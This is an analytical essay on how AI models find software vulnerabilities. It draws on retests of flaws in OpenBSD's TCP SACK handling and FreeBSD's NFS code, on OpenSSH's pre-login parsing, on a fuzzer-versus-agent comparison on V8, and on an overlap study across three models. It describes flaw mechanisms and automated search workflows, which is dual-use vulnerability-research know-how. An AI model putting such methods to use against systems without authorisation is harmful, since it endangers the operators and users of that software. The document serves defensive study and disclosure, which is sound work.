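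Finding a conflict also requires something close to program reasoning. Each setting can work as documented on its own, so a model has to work out what the program does when both are active. Class matching could still help with the hostname rules, because a model that had learned about the problem in one server could look for it in others. Anthropic's researchers had decided that conflicting settings were worth looking for, so the study doesn't show that Claude would have looked for them on its own.

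### How Anthropic checked the findings

Claude verified its findings by running the programs and recording which code they executed. When default settings exposed unnecessary code, it added a check to block access. The project's own tests and a separate set of regression tests then had to give the same results for the changed program as for the original. People reviewed any change that would affect users with other settings.

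An execution trace is good evidence that a request reaches a piece of code before login. It can't show that nobody needs the code, and the tests could miss a feature that few people use. But reachability is still much easier to check with a trace than severity, which also depends on how operators configure their servers and what they store there. Claude's better results on attack surface may therefore come partly from being able to check its answers.

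Code can also be reachable without being vulnerable. All 11 projects that meant to restrict features to logged-in users contained code that people who weren't logged in could reach, but Anthropic said these findings were not immediately exploitable on their own. The study therefore tested whether Claude could identify exposed code, without asking it to judge how much damage an attacker could do.

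### OpenSSH before login

In OpenSSH, Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code that anyone could reach without logging in. The code handled a type of digital signature called ML-DSA-44, which was off by default. The server processed a key of this type before checking whether its settings allowed it:

```python
stated_type, key_data = read_login_request()
key = parse_key(key_data)          # may run the experimental code
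if stated_type not in allowed_types:
    reject()
```

Anthropic reported the problem and supplied patches, and OpenSSH 10.5 moved the check ahead of the parsing. Claude then found two gaps. A client could misstate the type of key it was sending, and certificates provided another way to reach code that should have been blocked. OpenSSH 10.6 put the checks inside the parser, where they examine the type encoded in the key itself. The changes in that version cut the OpenSSH code reachable before login by about a fifth in a default build.

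The two gaps are better evidence against recall than the original problem is, because OpenSSH's developers had only just changed the code. The gaps don't rule out class matching, since programmers have long known not to trust a client's description of its own data. If version 10.5 used Anthropic's patches unchanged, Claude or the people working with it had also missed both gaps the first time.

### Choosing where to look

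Practitioners report that models do better once someone has decided which part of a program matters. In *Needle in the haystack*, devansh found that asking a model for all the vulnerabilities in a codebase produced long lists of generic weaknesses, some in code that no attacker could reach. Results improved when devansh started with a short threat model and then examined one part of the program at a time.

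One example was Parse Server, which provides data storage and user accounts for apps. According to its documentation, one administrator key can read everything but not change anything. devansh asked the model to write a threat model based on descriptions of the project's earlier CVEs. The threat model pointed to the read-only key, and devansh told the model to examine how the program handled it. Several functions checked whether a key had administrator rights but not whether it was read-only, which led to three CVEs.

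The model helped devansh choose the direction here. The old CVEs supplied a familiar kind of flaw, and the invariant came from the documentation. The model still had to find the functions that violated that invariant, much as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's informed trials. devansh reports more than 30 vulnerabilities from about two months of this work, but doesn't compare this with results from the vague prompt on the same projects.

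The security company elttam compared its own researchers with Claude. In *Cruising for Shells in Flowise*, Jahnke, Alex and Jia (2026) describe six ways they found to run code on servers that use Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows. Claude's security review raised some valid concerns, but the only flaw of this severity that it reported was an outdated component, vm2. The danger was real, but the vulnerability had already been published, so Claude could have found it by recognising the component.

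Claude was more useful after the researchers had found a flaw themselves. When they asked it for variants, it suggested another way to exploit the same flaw and pointed to a second function that also ran Python code. An attacker couldn't exploit the second function because the program encoded the user's input first.

Giving a model more direction can also narrow its search too much. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) summarises web security researcher James Kettle's warning that extra context can tie a model to known techniques. The same digest describes how WorkOS, which sells login software, asks models to look for places where a program separates things that belong together, such as a user and a customer account, or takes them from different sources. The Temporal flaw fits this description. Such an instruction is broad enough to apply to any application,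 but it also gives the model a class of flaw to match.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. The practitioners chose their own projects, knew a lot about security and mostly described what worked. elttam's comparison covered one program, and its researchers don't say how many times they ran Claude's review. open-kritt is another tool in PentesterLab's digest, and its developers have a better approach, which is to measure how often a method finds a known bug over many attempts.

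A controlled test could show what the human contributes by having one group of agents examine parts of a program chosen by an expert and another examine randomly chosen parts of the same size. ABSENTIA found far more flaws by assigning an agent to each route, without an expert choosing among them, so some of the benefit that practitioners report may come from giving a model less to read at once. If agents given the expert's choices found more flaws even when both groups had vulnerable code to examine, the expert would be contributing something else, such as an idea of what an attacker would want.

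## Retesting Mythos Preview's finds with other models

Several researchers have tested how much it helps a model when someone chooses the code it examines, using vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already found. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Over 99% of its finds were still unpatched, so the team described only a few. The other researchers then took the code containing two of these, in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD, and gave it to models that were easier to access.

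Mythos Preview had to pick out the suspicious code, recognise what was wrong with it and confirm the flaw. The retests help show which of these steps is hard.

### Anthropic's search and two of its finds

Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate each of a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. They then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated, with a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent could read the code, hypothesize a bug and run the program to test for it. A final agent checked whether each reported bug was real and important. On OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the one described here. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

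The OpenBSD flaw concerns TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data in the right order. With selective acknowledgement (SACK), a receiving computer can report which pieces have arrived after a gap, so the sender can resend only the missing data. OpenBSD keeps a list of those gaps. When an acknowledgement came in, the code checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible but didn't check the start.

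A wrong start is usually harmless. But TCP's 32-bit position numbers wrap around to zero, so OpenBSD orders two numbers by the shorter way around the circle. On a clock face, this rule puts 9 o'clock before 2 o'clock, because going back five hours from 2 is shorter than going forward seven. It also puts 9 o'clock after 4 o'clock. A start far outside the normal range could likewise count as both before the only gap in the list and after everything acknowledged so far. The code would then delete that gap and try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, crashing the machine.

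Missing bounds checks, wraparound and the use of deleted entries are well-documented mistakes. But finding this flaw requires reasoning about how the three combine in the program to make an apparently impossible condition true.

The FreeBSD flaw is much simpler and closely resembles the invented `set_label` function in the discussion of Linux patches. It was in a function that validates requests to NFS, a service for sharing files over a network. The developer markj (2026) explains in *rpcsec_gss* that the function copied part of a message into a buffer without checking that it fit. The buffer had room for 96 bytes, but that part of the message could be up to 400 bytes long. The fix checks the length before copying. Class matching could easily find a flaw like this, even though it had been in the code for 17 years.

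### Whole files and single functions

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a retest of both flaws with five other models. The researchers gave each model either the whole file or only the vulnerable function, and tested every combination eight times. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with access to tools.

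The table shows in how many of the eight runs a model's main finding was the right flaw, even if its explanation was incomplete.

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

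These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run tables, which differ slightly from its totals. They leave out a DeepSeek answer that described the OpenBSD flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.

The models succeeded in 66 of 80 runs when they saw only the function, but in 3 of 80 when they saw the whole file. Opus 4.6 recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time it saw the function alone, so its difficulty with the whole file must have been in picking out that function from all the other code that might look suspicious. ABSENTIA's route-by-route review and the phpIPAM test also suggested that models often recognise a flaw once something directs them to the right code.

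Semgrep's scoring makes the whole-file results look worse than they would be in practice. Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but reported something else first. Qwen did the same for OpenBSD in seven runs. If such secondary findings count, the models pointed to the right function in 21 of the 80 runs. Someone who checked every suspicion would have found both flaws, but would also have had to check the wrong ones.

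The function-only results for OpenBSD, on the other hand, look better than they are. Semgrep divided the flaw into three parts, which appear to be the missing bound, the wraparound and the invalid pointer left by the deleted entry. The models identified the wraparound in only four of 40 runs, including the one in which DeepSeek called the code safe. Opus 4.6 described the other two parts in all eight of its runs but the wraparound in just one. A class matcher could easily flag a missing bound and a risky pointer, so most of the successful runs recognised warning signs without explaining how the failure could happen.

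Semgrep reports no runs on the patched functions. Its prompt also told the models that there was a vulnerability to find, so they might have reported some of the same problems in the repaired code.

Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview, which might also have failed the whole-file test. Anthropic hasn't published how often the model found the SACK flaw when it started from the right file. Eight runs are too few to rule out a useful success rate, because a model that succeeds in 31% of runs would still fail all eight about one time in 20.

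### Small models and the repaired function

AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability discovery, had already tested whether small, cheap models could find the same flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models tested found the FreeBSD flaw when given only the vulnerable function. One of them, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The SACK flaw was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b, a larger open model, gave a full explanation of it, Kimi K2 gave a partial one, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

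A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objects that finding a bug in a few isolated lines is far easier than finding it among a million. Choosing the function tells the model where the problem is and implies that there is one. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search. AISLE's prompts also often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound. Most models missed that step in Semgrep's test, so GPT-OSS-120b's success with SACK is less impressive than it appears.

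The original test had no patched control. After publication, a reader called Chase Brower pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran both versions three times with each of these models:

| Model | Vulnerable function flagged | Repaired function cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
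| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable function but also raised 12 false alarms in 18 runs on the repaired one. The most common false alarm was that a negative length could get past the new check. C programs do have this kind of flaw, but it can't happen here because FreeBSD stores the length as a number that is never negative. If the models were class matching, we would expect them to report a familiar kind of flaw in code that rules it out, although the prompt may also have encouraged them to find something.

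GPT-OSS-120b did what a program reasoner should do, since it told the two FreeBSD versions apart every time and explained the SACK flaw. But it failed on an easier example from the OWASP Benchmark's small Java programs. Here is the logic in Python:

```python
values = ["safe", user_input, "moresafe"]
values.pop(0)            # removes "safe"
name = values[1]         # now "moresafe"
query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
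```

The code looks like SQL injection, but the user's input never reaches the query. GPT-OSS-120b still called it a critical flaw, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 misidentified the second item as the user's input. Opus 4.6 and the small GPT-OSS-20b gave the right answer. Fort concludes that security skill is uneven and doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size. The results also imply that a model can reason correctly about one piece of code and fall back on a familiar pattern in another, so it may be a mistake to ask which one a model does in general.

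### Adding a search procedure

In its next experiment, AISLE no longer told the models which function to examine. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes nano-analyzer, a simple program that goes through a codebase one file at a time. A model first writes a short security briefing on the file, including details such as where outside data enters. It then looks for flaws, guided by examples of common vulnerability classes. Over several rounds, it reviews each suspected flaw sceptically and can search the rest of the project for evidence.

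Fort tested six models on the whole FreeBSD file, running each three times on the vulnerable version and three times on the patched version. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the vulnerable version and reported it in one of 18 on the patched version. GPT-OSS-20b, which had flagged the patched function every time in the earlier test, cleared the patched file every time. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs on the vulnerable version, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's whole-file test. The two tests may have counted successes differently, but the procedure around a model evidently has a large effect on its results.

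The procedure also supplied some of the knowledge, because its prompts focused on memory errors in C and C++ and so indicated which classes of bug to look for. Such prompts are well suited to finding a missing length check, and Fort reports no comparable test on the SACK flaw. Nano-analyzer reliably detected only a handful of the zero-days that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort expects it to miss many of the more complex logic bugs.

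AISLE then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, and several were real. FreeBSD's NFS maintainer confirmed one, apparently a bug that had been fixed elsewhere in the code in 2017 but not in this part. AISLE also reported a memory error about 26 years old, which FreeBSD was still investigating. When Fort gave the file with this error to all six models, they found it in 17 of 19 runs. Nobody had published the bug, so the models can't have recalled it. But a small model had found it in the first place, so the test used a bug already known to be findable by a small model.

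Niels Provos, who added the faulty SACK code to OpenBSD in 1998, retested the flaw. On the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, he describes a workflow in which a coordinating agent assigns tasks to specialised agents. The agents record their hypotheses and results in a shared journal. They first look for a flaw by reading the code, then write a small program to test whether it is real.

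Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the SACK flaw this way by reading the old code, but it couldn't run OpenBSD to confirm the flaw. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 manually. Opus 4.6 wrote a fuzzer that tested the single function and found the triggering values, and the model later reproduced the crash on a running system. Provos knew the answer, so his guidance may have supplied some of the reasoning. Sonnet 4.6's result is better evidence, but Provos doesn't say how much code he gave it or how many false alarms it raised.

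After Provos improved the workflow, it found previously unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used projects. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, found one that was 18 years old. The program shortened a number too much before using it to reserve memory, another well-documented kind of mistake. Provos has withheld the projects' names until their maintainers publish fixes, so outsiders can't check these finds yet. He puts the cost of one investigation at about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. The workflow still needs a capable enough model, since a smaller Qwen model couldn't run it at all.

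### Whether the models had read about the flaws

Both flaws were public before anyone published a retest. OpenBSD (2026) dated its patch March 25, and FreeBSD (2026) published its advisory on March 26, crediting "Nicholas Carlini using Claude". Anthropic published its detailed explanation on April 7, and Semgrep published its results on April 17.

A public description helps a model only if the model learned from it or can look it up. Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1-0528, the version Semgrep tested, can't have learned about the flaws in training, because Opus was already in use in February and the DeepSeek version dates from May 2025. The testers don't give training cutoffs for newer models such as Qwen 3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1, so it's harder to rule out that those models remembered the flaws. Qwen mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight whole-file runs but the right FreeBSD function in only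 one. A model that had learned from that spring's security notices would probably have known about both.

If Semgrep's agents had web access, they could also have looked up the fixes, but their poor results on whole files make it unlikely that they did. The models in AISLE's first test had no tools, so they couldn't look up the fixes. Recall is therefore a weak explanation for most of the successes. The testers' choice of code and their hints are a much more serious concern.

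### What repeated attempts can explain

Nicholas Carlini described to Ptacek much the same procedure with Opus 4.6, a file-by-file search followed by verification. According to *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, it also worked for flaws other than memory errors, finding a SQL injection flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites.

Repeated attempts can make a rare success likely, and the effect is much larger here than in Anthropic's logic-bug test, which used three runs per bug. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is less than 1% in eight attempts but 63% in a thousand. A model that almost always fails Semgrep's test could therefore do well in a search as large as Anthropic's.

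But repetition doesn't explain why a model has a realistic chance of suggesting the right flaw. Fuzzers make far more attempts, yet they had missed a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a video-processing library. FFmpeg divides each picture into slices and records which slice each position belongs to. It used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice", but in a picture with enough slices, a real slice could get that number. Ordinary video has only a few slices per picture, so random changes to a video file would almost never create such a case. A reader of the code can notice that 65,535 has two meanings, either from experience with similar mistakes or by working through the code.

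Checking the reports filters out bad guesses, but how well it works depends on what the checker can observe. Carlini and colleagues had not seen a false alarm in FFmpeg because a tool detected every invalid memory access. A second reading by the same model is a much weaker check, since the model may repeat its error. GPT-OSS-20b wrongly flagged the repaired FreeBSD function three times out of three, so a majority vote would have confirmed the false alarm. GPT-OSS-20b's later success with nano-analyzer suggests that review works better when the model can search the surrounding code for evidence.

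When models get the same number of attempts, that number also can't explain the differences between them. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 produced at most about 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels and took complete control of the program in ten cases. This is Anthropic's own test, but it is good evidence that the model contributes something beyond the search procedure. That could be better reasoning, broader knowledge of flaws or more skill at building inputs.

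### One accepted vulnerability in curl

Mythos Preview found much less in curl, a tool and code library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes the scan in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Someone with access to the model scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code for him. The report, which he received on May 6, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

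After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one of the five reported vulnerabilities and planned to rate it low severity. Three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the team considered the other an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that the model didn't classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false alarms among them. The model seems to have been better at finding mistakes than at judging which ones were vulnerabilities.

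Over the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, probably including a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg points out that these earlier tools had easier bugs to find. Even so, he saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was significantly better, and concluded that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. The Swedish technology publication etn.se describes his provocation as partly strategic, because he expects people to run more AI tools on curl to prove him wrong.

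Stenberg also says that AI tools find new instances of established kinds of error, and that he hasn't seen one report a new kind of vulnerability. This fits class matching, and the scan's search for variants of curl's past CVEs encouraged it. But he credits AI tools with noticing when code contradicts its comments or a protocol's specification. To do that, a model has to work out what the code does and compare it with a stated rule, though the resulting bug can still belong to a familiar class.

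Curl may have had several vulnerabilities besides Mythos Preview's one accepted find. By late May, with about half of the release cycle still to go, the project had confirmed a record 12 for its next release. Mythos Preview's find was due to be published with that release, so at least 11 of the 12 probably came from other reports. Stenberg doesn't say how many of those flaws were in the version that Mythos Preview scanned, but its single scan missed any that were there and that the team hadn't yet fixed.

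## How far the finds of different models and a fuzzer overlap

When two searches of the same code find mostly the same flaws, those methods can probably find few others, whereas many flaws probably remain if the searches find different ones.

Comparing a model's finds with a fuzzer's can also help show how the model finds flaws. A fuzzer works without knowledge of past bug reports or of what a program is for. If it finds a flaw that a model also found, finding that flaw doesn't require either kind of knowledge, so the model's success is weak evidence about its method. Flaws that only the model finds are more informative, although a system that only matches known classes of flaw might recognise many of them too.

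### A fuzzer and a model on Chrome's JavaScript engine

Google regularly runs both the AI agent Big Sleep and Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, on V8, the part of its Chrome browser that executes JavaScript in web pages. Big Sleep found the SQLite flaw in 2024, and Google Project Zero hoped at the time that AI would find bugs that are difficult or impossible to find by fuzzing. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the vulnerabilities that the two systems reported from April to September 2026. Groß created Fuzzilli and leads V8's security team.

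Fuzzilli works on short programs like this invented one:

```javascript
function f(x) {
    const list = [x, x];
    return list.indexOf(x);
}
f(2.5);
```

Fuzzilli might replace 2.5 with a piece of text, or `indexOf` with another method, and run the result. If the new program reaches parts of V8 that earlier ones didn't, Fuzzilli keeps it for further changes. Fratric (2021), also of Project Zero, explains that this approach gives better results on modern JavaScript engines than writing each test program from scratch. Fuzzilli detects a bug when V8 crashes or fails an internal check, without using any information about what `indexOf` should return.

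Big Sleep reviews changes to V8's code once a day and writes a test program for any bug it finds. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually picks up a change within a few hours. Because the code is new, Big Sleep is unlikely to have found its bugs through recall, though new code can repeat an old mistake.

Which system did better depends on what Groß counted:

| Reports from April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
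|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep's early reports included many configuration problems that had little effect on security. A vulnerability counted as actionable if developers had made at least one fix that referred to it and nobody had marked the report as a duplicate or as intended behaviour. By this standard, 47% of Big Sleep's vulnerability reports were actionable, compared with 21% of Fuzzilli's. Groß calls the final result roughly a tie. He didn't compare the cost per bug, because Google hasn't tuned either system to minimise it.

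### Why the overlap was 25% or 60%

The two systems' reports had 25% of the specific bugs in common. If that is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities, they shared about 16. But Groß warns that this kind of comparison tends to underestimate overlap. Dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put the theoretical overlap, the share that both systems could have found, at roughly 60%.

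Timing could explain part of the gap. If Fuzzilli finds a flaw and a developer fixes it before Big Sleep's next daily review, Big Sleep can no longer report it, so the flaw counts as a find for Fuzzilli alone.

Duplicates are also hard to identify because Clusterfuzz, the system that files reports for both tools, compares crashes by the functions running at the time, and one bug can cause slightly different crashes. On May 11, Clusterfuzz filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day because the test program no longer caused the failure. Groß thinks developers had most likely fixed the same bug under another report.

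The higher figure could be too high for a different reason. A model's training data may have included information about vulnerabilities from 2023, so the model might now recognise some that it couldn't have found when they were new. Even with 60% overlap, only one of the two methods could find the other 40%, and Groß recommends using both.

### Bugs that suit one method

Slides from the security conference HITCON describe a fuzzer's new programs as basically one change away from those it has kept. When a bug needs three changes at once and none of them reaches new code on its own, the fuzzer discards the intermediate programs that would have led to the bug. Ganguly and Menzies (2025) likewise argue in *From Coverage to Causes* that coverage-guided fuzzers often ignore dangerous inputs because those inputs reach no new code. mechanicalnull's fuzzer ran into this problem with the enlarged version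 of the Sendmail bug. Someone who reads the code can write the input that triggers the bug without going through the intermediate steps.

Concurrency bugs, in which the result depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks finish, also remain hard to find by fuzzing, according to a talk about Fuzzilli by Groß and Smith. Mozilla found one when it searched Firefox with Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026). An attacker who had already taken over the process that displays a web page could exploit the timing to make the browser use memory it had released. To trigger another Firefox bug, the model simulated a malicious DNS server (DNS servers translate web names into addresses).

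Fuzzers also work poorly when a program accepts only structured input. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that random changes couldn't produce the meaningful inputs needed to reach the hardest Java vulnerabilities. This is less of a problem for V8 because Fuzzilli changes programs in an intermediate language and then translates them into valid JavaScript.

A fuzzer's main advantage is the number of inputs it can try. *FUZZILLI* (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023) presents a fuzzer designed to find flaws in just-in-time compilers, which translate JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. A mistake in such a compiler may depend on a combination of features that looks harmless in the source code. Fuzzilli can generate that combination without first identifying it as suspicious, while a model has to consider it to find the flaw.

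These are general tendencies, and a bug that only Big Sleep reported may be one that Fuzzilli would have found a week later. The overlap also depends heavily on the kind of bug. In the blind trials of Anthropic's logic-bug test, fuzzing found nothing, so it shared no bugs with code review. The V8 comparison probably includes few bugs of that kind, since Clusterfuzz mainly handles crashes. Maruccia reports in *Mozilla says Claude AI uncovered over 100 Firefox bugs* that many of the flaws Anthropic's model found in Firefox's JavaScript engine in early 2026 were of types that fuzzing usually finds. The model also found several classes of logic bug that fuzzers often miss.

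Mozilla later drew a much stronger conclusion in a blog post quoted in LWN's *Firefox*. It argues that elite researchers find bugs that fuzzers can't, largely by reasoning through source code, and that Mythos Preview is just as capable. Mozilla has studied the work of many such researchers, so its judgment deserves some weight, but the model could match their results without reasoning through code as they do.

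### Three models on the same three projects

The finds of different models overlapped even less in a test by Echo, the company that compared Mythos Preview's severity ratings with later ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that Echo gave two Java libraries and one JavaScript package to Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. All three models used the same search framework and ran once on each project.

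The nine runs produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeated reports, false alarms, unreachable code and behaviour that the documentation already described, which left 121 distinct potential issues (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*).

| Models that reported the issue | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| One | 100 |
| Two | 20 |
| All three | 1 |

Most of the 121 issues remain unconfirmed. Echo ran automated tests on 55 findings rated High or Critical to try to demonstrate the flaws, and 42 passed. Some of the 42 may be the same bug credited to more than one model, so at most about a third of the 121 issues had passed a test. Echo didn't test findings rated Medium or Low, and the projects' maintainers hadn't confirmed any of the results.

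Echo also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its co-founder Eylam Milner used the results to argue that running several models is only a first step, and that organisations need to validate findings and deliver fixes continuously.

Models can also notice the same behaviour and disagree about whether it is a flaw. In the JavaScript package, GLM-5.3 rated one issue Critical and Mythos 5.1 rated it High, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. Automated testing rated it Low. A count that leaves out behaviour a model examined and dismissed makes the models' searches look more different than they were.

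### Estimating what all three missed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and the same method can give a rough idea of how many issues all three models missed. If a biologist marks 100 fish, releases them, and finds marks on 20 of the next 100 caught, the lake probably holds about 500.

Suppose the projects contain *N* issues and each model has the same independent chance, *p*, of reporting any one of them. The expected numbers are:

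```text
missed by all three:    f0 = N × (1 − p)³
reported by one model:  f1 = 3 × N × p × (1 − p)²
reported by two models: f2 = 3 × N × p² × (1 − p)
```

Squaring the second line and dividing by the third gives three times the first, so *f0* = *f1*² / (3 × *f2*). Adding the issues that the models did report gives a formula developed by the statistician Anne Chao, here in its usual form for three samples:

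```text
N = 121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288
```

On this estimate, the three models together missed about 167 issues. The chance *p* is one in six, so we would expect all three models to report the same issue 288 / 6³ times, or about 1.3. Echo found one such issue. We would expect this small overlap if each model reported a random sixth of a larger pool, so it doesn't require the models to look for very different things. The result only weakly supports the calculation, though, because any number from zero to three would have been unsurprising.

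The formula's assumptions do not hold exactly. Some issues are easier to find than others, and models tend to find the same easy ones, which makes its estimate too low. For this reason, statisticians usually treat the estimate as a lower bound.

Other departures from the assumptions push the estimate up. Mythos 5.1 searched for about 198 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol for only 24. If Mythos 5.1's odds of reporting each issue were three times those of either other model, the same counts would imply about 140 missed issues instead of 167. The models may also tend to find issues in different code. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for six of the seven findings that passed testing on one Java library, and GLM-5.3 found six on the other that neither other model found. Such differences can keep overlap low even when few issues remain.

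False alarms matter most. They are more likely to come from one model than from two, so they raise *f1* and inflate the estimated total. If half of the 100 issues that only one model reported weren't real, the formula would give a total of about 113 instead of 288. The estimate therefore helps interpret the low overlap, but it shouldn't be used as a count of the vulnerabilities in these projects.

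### The same model run again

Echo's comparison has no control in which the same model searches the same code several times. If the results of three Mythos 5.1 runs had differed as much as those of the three models, that would be evidence of chance within each search, not of differences between the models.

Other tests suggest that chance could account for much of the low overlap between models. Snyk, which sells a code scanner, reports that nearly 50% of what it calls LLM-only vulnerability reports appeared in just one of five identical scans. If every report had the same chance of appearing in a given scan, that chance would be about 26%. In three scans by the same model, about 72% of the reports would then appear only once, not far below Echo's 83% for three different models. The comparison is rough, because Snyk tested different code and some reports are surely more repeatable than others.

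Semgrep's repeated runs of Claude Code on one application also gave inconsistent results. DZone reports that the findings differed each time, so the longer lists didn't simply add to the shorter ones.

A larger experiment, *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, ran 50 models ten times each on 50 published vulnerabilities. The researchers chose vulnerabilities that models found in some runs and missed in others, so the results exaggerate how erratic models are in general. Even so, repeated runs varied more than they would have if each had a fixed chance of success. The formula above assumes a fixed chance, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

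The strongest model in that experiment would find about 27 of the 50 vulnerabilities in a single pass. Scanning repeatedly with that model would cost $41 to reach an 80% chance of finding at least 45, while a group of cheap models would cost less than $1. This could mean that different models miss different vulnerabilities, so adding a second model would help more than repeating the first. But cheap models can also make many more attempts for the same money. Comparing a mix of models with repeated runs of one model, using the same number of attempts, would separate the two effects.

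When only one model finds a flaw, the reason may also lie more in its instructions than in the model. Gemma4, a small open model, found three real flaws that much larger models had missed, and SRLabs attributes this to prompt design. The model gave incomplete results with one large prompt but useful ones when the researchers divided the work into six narrow tasks. Echo's shared framework reduces this problem, but it can still suit one model better than another.

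### One flaw, several possible routes

Overlap is good evidence of how much of a program a search has covered. If a single run reports only about a sixth of the issues, as in the calculation above, a run that finds nothing gives a maintainer little reassurance. This is true whether the model reasons or matches patterns, because either way it can skip a file or stop checking a possible bug too early.

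The amount of overlap between models' finds can't show whether they find vulnerabilities through understanding or through learned patterns. Models that learned the same patterns from the same bug reports would tend to agree, and so would models that reasoned well, because they would reach the same correct answers.

Suppose Big Sleep finds that V8 mishandles a list that shrinks while a function is reading it. The model may have recognised a well-known kind of bug, or it may have traced how the list's length changes in this particular function. We can't tell which from whether Fuzzilli also finds the flaw. If it does, we learn only that random changes were enough to trigger the flaw.

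Researchers could learn more from the 100 issues that only one of Echo's models reported. Once maintainers have confirmed and fixed the real ones, researchers could show the other two models the relevant code before and after each fix. If those models could tell the versions apart and explain which rule the flawed one broke, they probably missed the issue because of where they searched. If they couldn't, the first model must have known or worked out something that the others hadn't. To find out whether it knew this or worked it out, researchers would have to change the rule in the program and see whether its answer changed too.
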